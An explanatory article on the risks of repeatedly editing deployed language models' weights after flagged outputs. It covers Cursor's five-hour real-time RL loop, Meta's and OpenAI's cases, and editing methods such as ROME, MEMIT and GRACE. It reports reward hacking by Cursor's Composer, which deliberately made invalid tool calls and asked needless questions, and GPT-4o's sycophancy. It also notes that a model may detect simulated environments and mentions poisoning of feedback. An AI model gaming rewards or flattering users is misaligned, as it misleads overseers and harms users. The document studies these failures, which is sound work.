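# Repeated weight edits to deployed AI models in response to flagged outputs, and how their risks compound

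## How does a deployed model get updated from its flagged outputs?

In a repair loop, a person or program checks a deployed AI model's outputs and flags some as bad, the developer changes the model's internal numbers (weights) in response, and the changed model goes back into use, where its outputs go through the same check. Some companies repeat this loop every few months, and at least one can repeat it several times a day. Researchers have also built methods that repair a model after every error. One repair is rarely alarming, but repetition creates difficulty because each repair may start from a model that earlier repairs have altered.

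### Weights, and why they usually stay fixed

The model's internal numbers are called weights. A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. Each weight contributes to many different answers, so a change that corrects one answer can disturb others that nobody was checking.

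Developers normally train a language model once, freeze its weights and deploy it (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). This is partly because training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

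Customers also influence how models get updated. A firm that has tested its software against one version of a model wants the same behaviour next month, and sellers accommodate this. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never changes the weights behind an existing model name and releases improved versions under new names. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* likewise offers "snapshots" that let customers lock in one version. But the name "chat-latest" points to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an update to it on June 24, 2026. Customers who build on that name automatically receive repairs and any new faults.

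A fixed model is also easier to vouch for, because test results describe the particular weights that went through the tests.

### One flagged output, start to finish

Suppose a health assistant tells a user that a healthy adult may take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, when the usual limit is 4. The model stays the same until a person or program marks this output as bad. For example, the user may press a thumbs-down button, or a program that scans medical answers may score it as dangerous. The person or program that judges the output is the detector, and the judgement is the flag.

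The developer then decides what to do about the flagged output. *OCRR* (Grassi, 2026), a benchmark for systems that take corrections while in use, sets out three options: ignore the error, queue the correction for the next round of retraining (hours to days away), or update the model at once. The developer also needs to know the right answer, which a flag does not always include. A thumbs-down on a wrong dose, for example, does not include the correct one. If a reviewer writes in "4 grams", the developer can train the model towards that answer. If the developer has only a rating, they usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely.

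The developer then changes the model's weights, either through an edit or through further training. An edit is a small, targeted change meant to correct one fact or behaviour. Researchers judge it partly by its generality, meaning that it also holds for rephrased prompts ("how many 500 mg tablets can I take in a day?" should now get the answer eight), and by its locality, meaning that it doesn't change answers to unrelated prompts (the answer about ibuprofen should stay the same). Further training uses many flagged outputs together and can shift every weight in the model a little.

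Either way, the result is a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. Before it replaces the current one, it has to pass the release gate, a set of tests that the developer chooses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such gate. OpenAI runs standard tests of maths, coding and chat, has experienced staff talk with the model, runs safety tests for serious misuse, and then has a small group of users try the new version. It had used its measurements of hallucination (made-up facts) and deception more to track progress than to block launches, but after a bad update in April 2025 it promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

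If the checkpoint passes, users start talking to it and the detector runs on the new conversations. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole cycle takes about five hours for Composer, the model in Cursor's coding tool.

A model can now carry out several of these steps on itself. Fan and colleagues gave an open model of 27 billion parameters (roughly, weights) its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and the means to test changes, but no training tools. In the stricter version of the experiment, each submission had to be preceded by a check on problems hidden from the model. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Two of the edits it submitted gave significant gains on 490 new problems, the larger being 6.6 percentage points. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, working without that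 outside check, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These results are good evidence for the value of the release gate, but the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when such edits accumulate, because each session began from the original weights.

### Who raises the flags

Users flag the most outputs. They rate answers, complain in their next message, and sometimes supply the correct answer. In *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025), for example, the device's owner gives the right label for an item that the model has misclassified. Ratings measure how much a user liked an answer, which is only loosely related to whether it was true. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

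Automatic classifiers are small models that score text for one kind of fault, such as hate speech or dangerous medical advice. They take little enough compute to run on all traffic. A model judge is a larger and more flexible detector. It is a language model that reads a question and an answer and outputs a verdict. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) built a loop in which a small model answers maths questions, a judge accepts or rejects each answer, and the small model trains on corrected versions of the rejected answers.

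Human reviewers see far fewer outputs, but they can notice faults that no metric covers. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the results from the test sets and the user trial looked good. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called that the wrong decision.

A removal request differs from other flags because the output may be accurate. For example, a person may want their address removed from the model, or a publisher may want a book removed. The developer responds by unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model no longer reproduces the chosen data or knowledge. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning and editing as related ways to update a model in use, with considerable overlap in method. Removals recur, as other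 repairs do. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests ten successive rounds of removing harmful components, each applied to the model produced by the previous round.

All of these detectors make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm is a good output that the detector flags. For example, the assistant might correctly warn that more than 4 grams of paracetamol can damage the liver, and a classifier built to catch talk of self-harm might flag the warning because it mentions overdose. A miss is a bad output that the detector doesn't flag, as when the assistant fluently and confidently gives the threshold as 6 grams and the user clicks thumbs-up.

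Papers use different terms for the judge's two kinds of mistake. Rajput and colleagues call the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, its "blind-spot rate", while *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) calls false alarms "false rejections" and misses "false accepts". A false alarm becomes training material and pushes the model away from something it was doing right, whereas a miss never becomes a correction, so the loop does nothing to fix it. Misses are also hard to count. Rajput and colleagues could measure them only because they used maths problems with known answers and hid those answers from the judge. A company handling open-ended questions would have to pay people to check outputs that nobody had flagged.

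### Right away, or in bulk

Developers can edit the model as soon as each error is flagged, or collect flagged errors and release periodic updates.

The research case for immediate edits goes back to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), which argues that errors in a deployed model arrive one after another and that some need fixing before anyone has gathered new training data. Its examples are a model that produces hate speech and a model that has missed an important change in the world. Retraining for each error would be far too slow and expensive. The paper's figure for training LLaMA, an early open language model, is 21 days on 2,048 processors at a cost of more than $2.4 million.

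So they pose the problem as editing the same model hundreds to thousands of times in a row, with only the failed input and its corrected answer to work from, since the original training data is often secret or too large to use. After each edit the model should do three things:

- give the corrected answer to the input that failed
- keep the corrections from all earlier edits
- behave on its original training data as it did before anyone edited it.

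The second and third conditions get harder to meet as edits accumulate. The models in these experiments were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Commercial developers have tended to favor periodic updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in roughly its first year, each combining many adjustments that staff had first tested separately. The company says that training for these updates starts from the pre-trained base model, before any fine-tuning, which suggests that damage in one update's weights need not carry into the next. The training data and scoring rules may still carry over.

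The developer also chooses which weights each edit starts from. Sequential editing applies each edit to the model left by the previous one. Suppose the developer fixes the paracetamol answer on Monday, a museum's opening hours on Tuesday and a misattributed quotation on Wednesday. Wednesday's edit then starts from weights that Monday's and Tuesday's edits have already changed. Batch editing computes one weight change that satisfies all the edits together, starting from the original model. In this example, the developer would go back to last week's weights on Wednesday and compute a single change that makes all three corrections.

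Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, define the pair in much this way and found that models can take far more edits before degrading when the edits are made in a batch. But a simple batch method has to store every past edit and redo the calculation whenever a new one arrives. Some designs fall between the two approaches. *REPAIR* (2025), a closed-loop editing method, groups each incoming correction with leftover errors from earlier ones and trains on them in small batches.

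### Fixes that leave the weights alone

A developer can respond to a flagged output without changing the model's weights, because the public uses a system in which the model is only one component. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT‑5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Most of this surrounding software is easier to change than the model. Even where Anthropic promises fixed weights, it may update the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word without changing the model's name, and customers occasionally notice small differences.

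A filter can block the 6-gram answer within minutes of someone writing the rule, and removing the rule undoes the block. But the user then gets a refusal instead of the correct dose. A developer can supply the correct dose in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. This is also quick. In April 2025 OpenAI softened the effects of the faulty GPT‑4o update with a new system prompt late on a Sunday night, whereas restoring the previous model, begun on the Monday, took around 24 hours. However, the model has to process the system prompt again for every conversation. One line about paracetamol adds little processing, but thousands of such lines would slow each answer and make it harder for the model to attend to each one.

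Retrieval searches a trusted database for text relevant to the question, such as a dosing guideline, and adds it to the prompt. Updating the database keeps facts current, and deleting a document withdraws the fix. Retrieval works only when the search finds the right document, and it suits facts better than habits such as flattery, which no document can fix. Some research systems store corrections in a similar way. GRACE, for example, leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps its fixes in an added lookup table.

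A weight change, however, is permanent and adds no computation when the model answers. Fan and colleagues cite both advantages in favour of their method, contrasting it with a better prompt, which is gone once the task ends. A weight change also stays in the model when people download it and run it without the developer's filters. But its effects are harder to confine.

Grassi tested repeated corrections in a narrow setting, classifiers that sort short customer queries into categories. The systems started without ten of 77 banking categories and had to learn them from corrections. A system that stored each correction and looked up the nearest matches reached 88.7% accuracy on the new categories and kept 95.4% on the old ones. A larger language model that updated a small set of added weights after every correction reached 77.1% on the new categories, but its accuracy on the old ones fell from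 67.5% to 10.8%. Updating a single simple layer did much less harm, with 92.8% accuracy on the old categories, but reached only 54.4% on the new ones. Grassi designed the system that stored corrections, and notes that weight updates might work better if corrections were applied in batches or mixed with old examples. The results still give reason for caution about changing a model's weights after each flagged output.

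Developers combine these methods. For the April 2025 fault, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists a return to the earlier model, changes to training and system prompts, more guardrails and wider user feedback. In such a combination, a prompt or filter that hides a fault also hides it from a detector that sees only the finished answer, so the fault may stay in the weights unnoticed until someone removes the prompt or filter.

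### How the harm builds up

Harm can accumulate in the loop in four ways. First, edits interfere with one another. Liu and colleagues describe later edits that erase earlier ones and degrade general abilities, in severe cases until the model collapses and becomes useless. Second, detector errors cause each round of updates to train the model on false alarms and leave missed faults uncorrected. Third, attackers can deliberately cause harmful changes by poisoning, which means supplying data or feedback that will teach the model what they want in the next update. Wang and colleagues survey such attacks on fine-tuning data. Fourth, records are missing or incomplete. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had said too little about what each update changed. Without an edit log, a lasting record of every weight change with its trigger, author and test results, a developer who finds a fault months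 later may be unable to tell which edit caused it.

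## Which companies update live models this way, and what have they seen?

Companies have published little about updating models in live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, describes the fastest update cycle on record, and Meta and Tencent report slower ones. OpenAI has explained how one update to ChatGPT went wrong. All four use the combined reactions of many users to change a model's general behaviour. None describes fixing flagged answers one at a time with small edits, so their experience is better evidence about faulty rewards than about edits that interfere with each other.

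### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding model, writes and edits code for users. Most of its training happens before release. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started with an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code-heavy data, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in settings that closely imitate the real product.

Jackson and colleagues explained in March 2026 that a simulated user is much harder to build than a simulated computer. The model may also behave differently in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake.

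Cursor therefore adds a stage of training on real use, which it calls real-time RL:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards, which are numerical scores.
2. Cursor calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights, and applies the changes.
3. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
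4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint behind "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

Cursor keeps the cycle to about five hours so that the rewards it trains on reflect the model's current behaviour. If it trained on last month's conversations, it might correct habits the model no longer has, and could push a useful habit too far. Even fresh data is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of it.

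Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor published them without sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor says it can release updates as often as every five hours, but it hasn't said how many it has released in a row or whether later updates undid any earlier gains, so it remains unknown whether damage compounds across its updates.

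### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward through behaviour that doesn't do the job.

The first involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files or run terminal commands. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer was penalized for attempting a hard task and failing, but not for making an invalid call on the same task. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Its average reward is −0.4, which is lower than the zero for a discarded example. Training therefore made honest attempts at such tasks less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, until Composer was, in Cursor's description, deliberately making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid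 calls in the data and scoring them as negative examples.

The second involved Composer avoiding risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, while a question could not because there was no code to judge. Composer should ask when a request is ambiguous, such as when a user wants "the search" to run faster and the program has three searches. But the reward function never discouraged further questions, so Composer asked more and edited less. Cursor says editing rates would have fallen steeply if it hadn't intervened. It noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though it hasn't published the new formula.

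Both faults began when the reward system failed to penalise bad behaviour. Under reinforcement learning, a missed fault can spread because training makes unpenalised behaviour more common relative to penalised behaviour.

### Do real users expose the cheating?

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argues that the hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and won't put up with cheating, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report.

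This argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition Cursor itself states. In both of Cursor's cases, it didn't. Users may well have disliked the broken calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so that dislike couldn't affect the model's training. Cursor found the needless questions through its monitoring, not through a drop in reward.

An experiment at Meta is stronger evidence against the argument, because users rewarded the fault. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji. They used its predictions as one of three rewards for the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested two strengths of the heart reward on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The stronger setting raised the rate of hearts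 by 28%, but it also lowered the helpfulness score by 16% and raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%.

The farewells arose because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a message containing "bye" in the training data was twice as likely as an average message to get one. Some conversations with the new model became a string of goodbyes to a user who hadn't asked to leave. Han and colleagues found the pattern by reading replies and counting words, since the increase in hearts made the model look better. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

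Cursor's users are probably better judges than Meta's, since bad code tends to fail eventually and a needlessly cheerful goodbye doesn't. But programmers also keep code they know is poor. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) train Tencent's coding assistant on the code its users end up with, and warn that this code may be a temporary compromise. Composer's headline measure, whether an edit persists, has the same weakness. Using feedback from real users avoids the errors that come from simulating a person badly, but someone still has to look for behaviour that the reward fails to measure.

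### Tab and the value of silence

Before Composer, Cursor used live training on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. It therefore produces a lot of evidence about which suggestions people want.

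Cursor illustrates the reward with a simplified example. Suppose it wants Tab to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will stay silent below that point. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

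Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out each Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from fewer unwanted interruptions.

Making no suggestion was a safe choice for Tab, much as asking a clarifying question was for Composer, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back and had chosen how much. The balance is easy to get wrong. Tencent's team found that including too many training examples in which the right response was no suggestion made their model too reluctant to help. With 50,000 training examples, they got the best results from one such example for every ten ordinary ones.

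### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates its models far less often than Cursor, but its best-known failure also involved user ratings. An update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger mental health.

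In the first of two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, came out on May 2 and gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But training combines many rewards, and adding one reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

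Besides the ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but there isn't enough evidence to say they caused the failure on their own.

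OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. The expert testers who felt uneasy hadn't been told to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. It therefore wasn't an independent check, and it was likely to favour a flattering model.

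The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and then withdrew the update. Users helped expose the fault, as Cursor's argument would predict, but only after everyone had the update, and staff had to interpret the feedback. OpenAI's slow update schedule also helped. In the two days between the end of the rollout and Sunday's decision, a five-hour loop could have produced nine or ten more checkpoints, each trained on reactions to a flattering model.

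### How far live updating has spread

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer series of updates at Meta, covering 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight versions came after the public launch in July 2024, roughly one a month, and Meta trained them partly on conversations from live use. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight increased both how regularly and how much people used the characters.

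Version 12 was the exception, as the amount of engagement from real users fell by 2.9%. The team's reward model, a program that scores replies, had rated version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

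Nie and colleagues also decided against using predicted thumbs-up ratings directly as a reinforcement learning reward. Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question and then approved the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Training on Meta's ratings would therefore have produced too few questions, the opposite of the problem Cursor had with Composer. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and the team linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

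Specialisation made the model worse at hard maths problems, on which version 7 scored 50.5%, against 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. But most of the general test scores held steady or improved between versions 2 and 7, so there is little sign that damage built up from one version to the next. Meta's team describes its training as starting from the original Llama 3.1 weights, which suggests that new versions reuse earlier data and reward models more than altered weights. The results are encouraging for periodic retraining, but provide little evidence about a loop in which every update starts from the last one.

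Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. But Dong and colleagues used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for their main training and spent those months improving how they extracted, cleaned and mixed the data. The increase is good evidence that users' corrections are useful training data, but not that the model was learning continuously.

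Other companies use feedback before release. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling et al., 2026) describes a bug-finding model that Cognition and Applied Compute retrained repeatedly after colleagues tried it. When testers complained about false bug reports that checking a variable's definition would have ruled out, the developers gave the model tools for looking up definitions and trained it again. Cursor's training of Composer 2.5, also before release, comes closest to repairing single errors. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, that one mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point. The reminder makes a "teacher" model less likely to choose the wrong tool, and Cursor adjusts Composer's weights towards the teacher's choices for that turn only.

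Claims that xAI updates its live Grok models this way are harder to support. In February 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2, and Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* inferred that a continuous process must be behind them. This is speculation, since new prompts, new tools or ordinary retraining could also produce weekly improvements. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported in June that Musk planned frequent new models and that Grok 4.5 had used coding data from Cursor. But a company can train on data from a product without updating a live model. The developer's own account, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), describes a conventional process in which a longer training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were followed by a release under a new name.

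The phrase "continual learning" is ambiguous because an AI agent can learn through changes to its weights, to the software around the model, or to the instructions and skills it is given (Chase 2026, *Continual learning for AI agents*). Arize, a vendor describing its own market, says in *Continual learning for AI agents and LLM systems* that most companies start by changing something other than the weights.

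Researchers are still working towards what Cursor already does. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a loop in which a model keeps learning from its use after release. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tested such a loop on an 8-billion-parameter model with simulated users. The model improved in both rounds of training under every method compared, but two rounds are too few to reveal slow damage.

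Of these accounts, only Cursor's describes changing a released model's weights several times a day. The company now wants to adapt the loop to longer tasks, where users respond once every few hours or less often, and is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Feedback on a finished task should be clearer than feedback on a single edit, but there will be less of it, and a fault could go unnoticed for longer.

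## How is one flagged error corrected in the weights?

Cursor, Meta and OpenAI correct general habits by adjusting many weights at once, but researchers have also developed ways to correct a single error. A developer can calculate a small change to one layer, add a part that acts only on the failing input, or train the model on the corrected answer. These methods can work well for a single factual error, such as a wrong dose. They are less reliable for bad behaviour, because the flagged output is one instance of a fault, and the developer doesn't know how far that fault extends.

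### What counts as a successful repair

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, turn generality and locality into exact measures, along with two others, for a model that receives a series of edits:

- **Success** is the share of edits after which the model gives the corrected answer to the prompt that failed.
- **Generality** is the same share for rephrased versions of those prompts.
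- **Locality** is how much of the model's other performance survives. If the original model answered 900 of 1,000 unrelated questions correctly and the edited model answers 855, it has retained 95%.
- **Edit retention** is the share of all past corrections that the final model still gets right.

This kind of locality score counts correct answers, so it doesn't change when an edit turns a harmless wrong answer into a dangerous one. It also depends on which unrelated prompts the tester picks.

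### Solving for the new weights

The best-known editing methods find the place where a model seems to hold a fact and calculate new weights there. Kevin Meng and colleagues published two of them in 2022: ROME, which changes one fact, and MEMIT, which changes thousands at once. Both edit the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each of these layers processes every word's internal representation separately, using two large grids of weights (matrices). The first matrix turns the incoming signal into a pattern of activity, and the second turns that pattern into an output for later layers.

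Meng's team treated the second matrix, *W*, as a store of facts. The pattern of activity is a key, *k*, and the output is a value, *v*, so looking up a fact means calculating *Wk* = *v*. In "The maximum daily dose of paracetamol is", the key would be the pattern at the word "paracetamol", and the value would represent what the model associates with the drug.

To find the right layer, they added noise to the subject of a sentence until the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. States in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, had a strong effect. The editor records the key at that point, *k*ₑ. It then searches for a value, *v*ₑ, that makes the model answer "4 grams" when substituted for the layer's normal output.

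ROME then looks for a new matrix, *W*′, that stores the new pair exactly and fits the old pairs as closely as possible:

minimise ‖*W*′*K* − *V*‖² subject to *W*′*k*ₑ = *v*ₑ

*K* and *V* hold the old keys and values as columns, and the double bars stand for the sum of squared errors. If the existing *W* is already the best fit to the old pairs, the solution is:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ)(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ), where *C* = *KK*ᵀ

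The first bracket is the correction the output needs. The rest of the formula determines how much of that correction each other input receives. For another key *k*, the share is *k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* divided by *k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ. The matrix *C* summarises the keys in a sample of ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on common keys.

MEMIT drops the exact constraint and adds the errors on the new pairs to the sum it minimises. With the new keys in *K*₁ and the new values in *V*₁, the solution is:

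*W*′ = *W* + (*V*₁ − *WK*₁)*K*₁ᵀ(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The developer can scale *C* up to protect old facts more strongly, but the edit then stores the new ones less exactly. MEMIT also spreads the correction over several layers.

### A worked edit

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the value's first entry is the maximum grams per day and its second is the number of doses. *W* has the rows (6, −3) and (4, 0.75), the paracetamol key is (1, 0), and the ibuprofen key is (0.6, 0.8).

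For paracetamol, *W* gives 6 grams in four doses, which is 2 grams too much. For ibuprofen, it gives 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 grams in three doses, which is the usual limit without a prescription.

We start with *C* as the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally common. The required correction is (−2, 0), which ROME applies by subtracting 2 from the top-left weight. The output for paracetamol is now 4 grams. But the ibuprofen key overlaps with the paracetamol key by 0.6, so the output for ibuprofen changes by 0.6 of the correction and drops from 1.2 grams to zero.

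Suppose a user flags the ibuprofen answer and the developer repairs it the same way. The second edit adds 0.72 and 0.96 to the top row. Ibuprofen returns to 1.2 grams, but paracetamol rises to 4.72.

A better estimate of *C* reduces the damage. If the sample of ordinary text contains one key along each axis and nine ibuprofen questions, the formula changes the top row to about (4, −1.72), and ibuprofen falls only to 1.02 grams. Solving for both facts together avoids the damage in this small example, because the top row (4, −1.5) satisfies both.

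| Edit | Paracetamol (g per day) | Ibuprofen (g per day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.2 |
| ROME, *C* = identity | 4 | 0 |
| A second ROME edit, to restore ibuprofen | 4.72 | 1.2 |
| ROME, with nine ibuprofen questions in *C* | 4 | 1.02 |
| MEMIT, one fact, *C* = identity | 5 | 0.6 |
| Both facts solved together | 4 | 1.2 |

The overlap that damages the ibuprofen answer also extends the correction to rephrased paracetamol questions. One with the key (0.96, 0.28) would receive 96% of the correction. But a different question with a similar key would receive a similar share, so there is a trade-off between generality and locality. Unrelated keys in a real model usually overlap much less than the keys for these two drugs, and one edit may do little visible harm. The disturbances can still add up over a long series of edits, so later methods such as AlphaEdit are designed to confine each change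 to directions that barely overlap with the keys of old facts.

### Adding a part instead

An editing method can correct an error without changing the old weights by adding new ones. Huang and colleagues' Transformer-Patcher adds one neuron, or "patch", to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake, or one for each wrong word if the model generated several.

A patch has a key, a bias and a value. It multiplies the incoming signal by the key and adds the bias. If the result is positive, the patch multiplies its value by that result and adds it to the layer's output. Otherwise it does almost nothing. Suppose the two drug questions reach the layer as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the patch has key (1, 0), bias −0.8 and value (−10, 0). For paracetamol the result is 0.2, so the patch takes 2 grams off the answer. For ibuprofen it is −0.2, so the patch stays off and the dose remains correct. The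 bias gives the patch a cut-off, which ROME's change to *W* lacks.

Training sets these numbers. One part of the training objective rewards the correct answer, another rewards the patch for switching on at the failed prompt, and a third penalises it for switching on at a stored sample of earlier inputs. That sample only approximates what else users might ask, so an unusual question could still trigger the patch. Huang and colleagues report that, in tests on models of 110 million and 139 million parameters, the method corrected up to thousands of errors while almost fully preserving the models' other performance.

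GRACE, the lookup-table method of Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches its corrections to one layer of the model. Each entry contains a key (the internal signal that the failed prompt produced), a replacement value and a radius. When a new prompt arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the prompt's signal lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer computes its output with its original weights. GRACE learns each value with 100 steps of training.

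In GRACE, the radius determines which other questions a correction affects, as overlap does in ROME. The two drug keys in the example are about 0.89 apart, so with a radius of 1, the paracetamol correction would also apply to the ibuprofen question and could return 4 grams for it. If someone then corrects the ibuprofen answer, GRACE gives each entry a radius of half the distance between them, about 0.45. If a nearby new correction has the same answer as an existing entry, GRACE widens that entry's radius instead of adding another entry.

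After 1,000 corrections to a 60-million-parameter question-answering model, GRACE had an F1 score (word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1) of 0.96 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on the model's original test, down from 0.72 before editing. It needed only 137 entries because many corrections shared an answer. On a harder task, replacing false sentences in biographies, almost every correction was unique, so GRACE came close to memorising each one separately, using 1,341 entries for 1,392 edits.

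Other add-on methods target behaviour. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) places a trained sequence of 50 artificial "words" before every prompt, which adds 0.003% to the parameter count of one Llama model. Training pushes the patched model's answers towards those of a safer reference model, and this reduced toxic language and gender bias in the paper's tests. The developer must already have such a reference model, and the prefix affects every conversation, including those that had no problem.

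### Training on the corrected answer

Fine-tuning treats a corrected failure as a new training example. The developer calculates a loss, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is about 4.6 when *p* is 1% and about 0.1 when *p* is 90%. The training algorithm works out how each weight affects the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this until the model gives the right answer.

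Fine-tuning needs no theory of where the fact is stored, and it works for a refusal or a change of tone as well as for a dose. But nothing in the loss penalizes changes to the model's answers about ibuprofen. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a fact-checking model on each mistake in turn, every correction worked at first. However, the corrections held for only 61% of rephrased prompts, and the final model retained 59% of the corrections.

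The usual remedy is to include other examples in the training. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters. Plain fine-tuning reduced their question-answering model's score on its original test from 0.72 to 0.56. When they also retrained it periodically on all past corrections, it scored 0.99 on those corrections but only 0.27 on the original test.

Developers can also penalise changes in the model's answers to other prompts. A common penalty uses KL divergence, which here measures how far the edited model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty can only protect the kinds of prompt that the developer includes when calculating it. When Huang and colleagues corrected one example at a time, such penalties did little to preserve unrelated answers.

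### From a wrong fact to a bad habit

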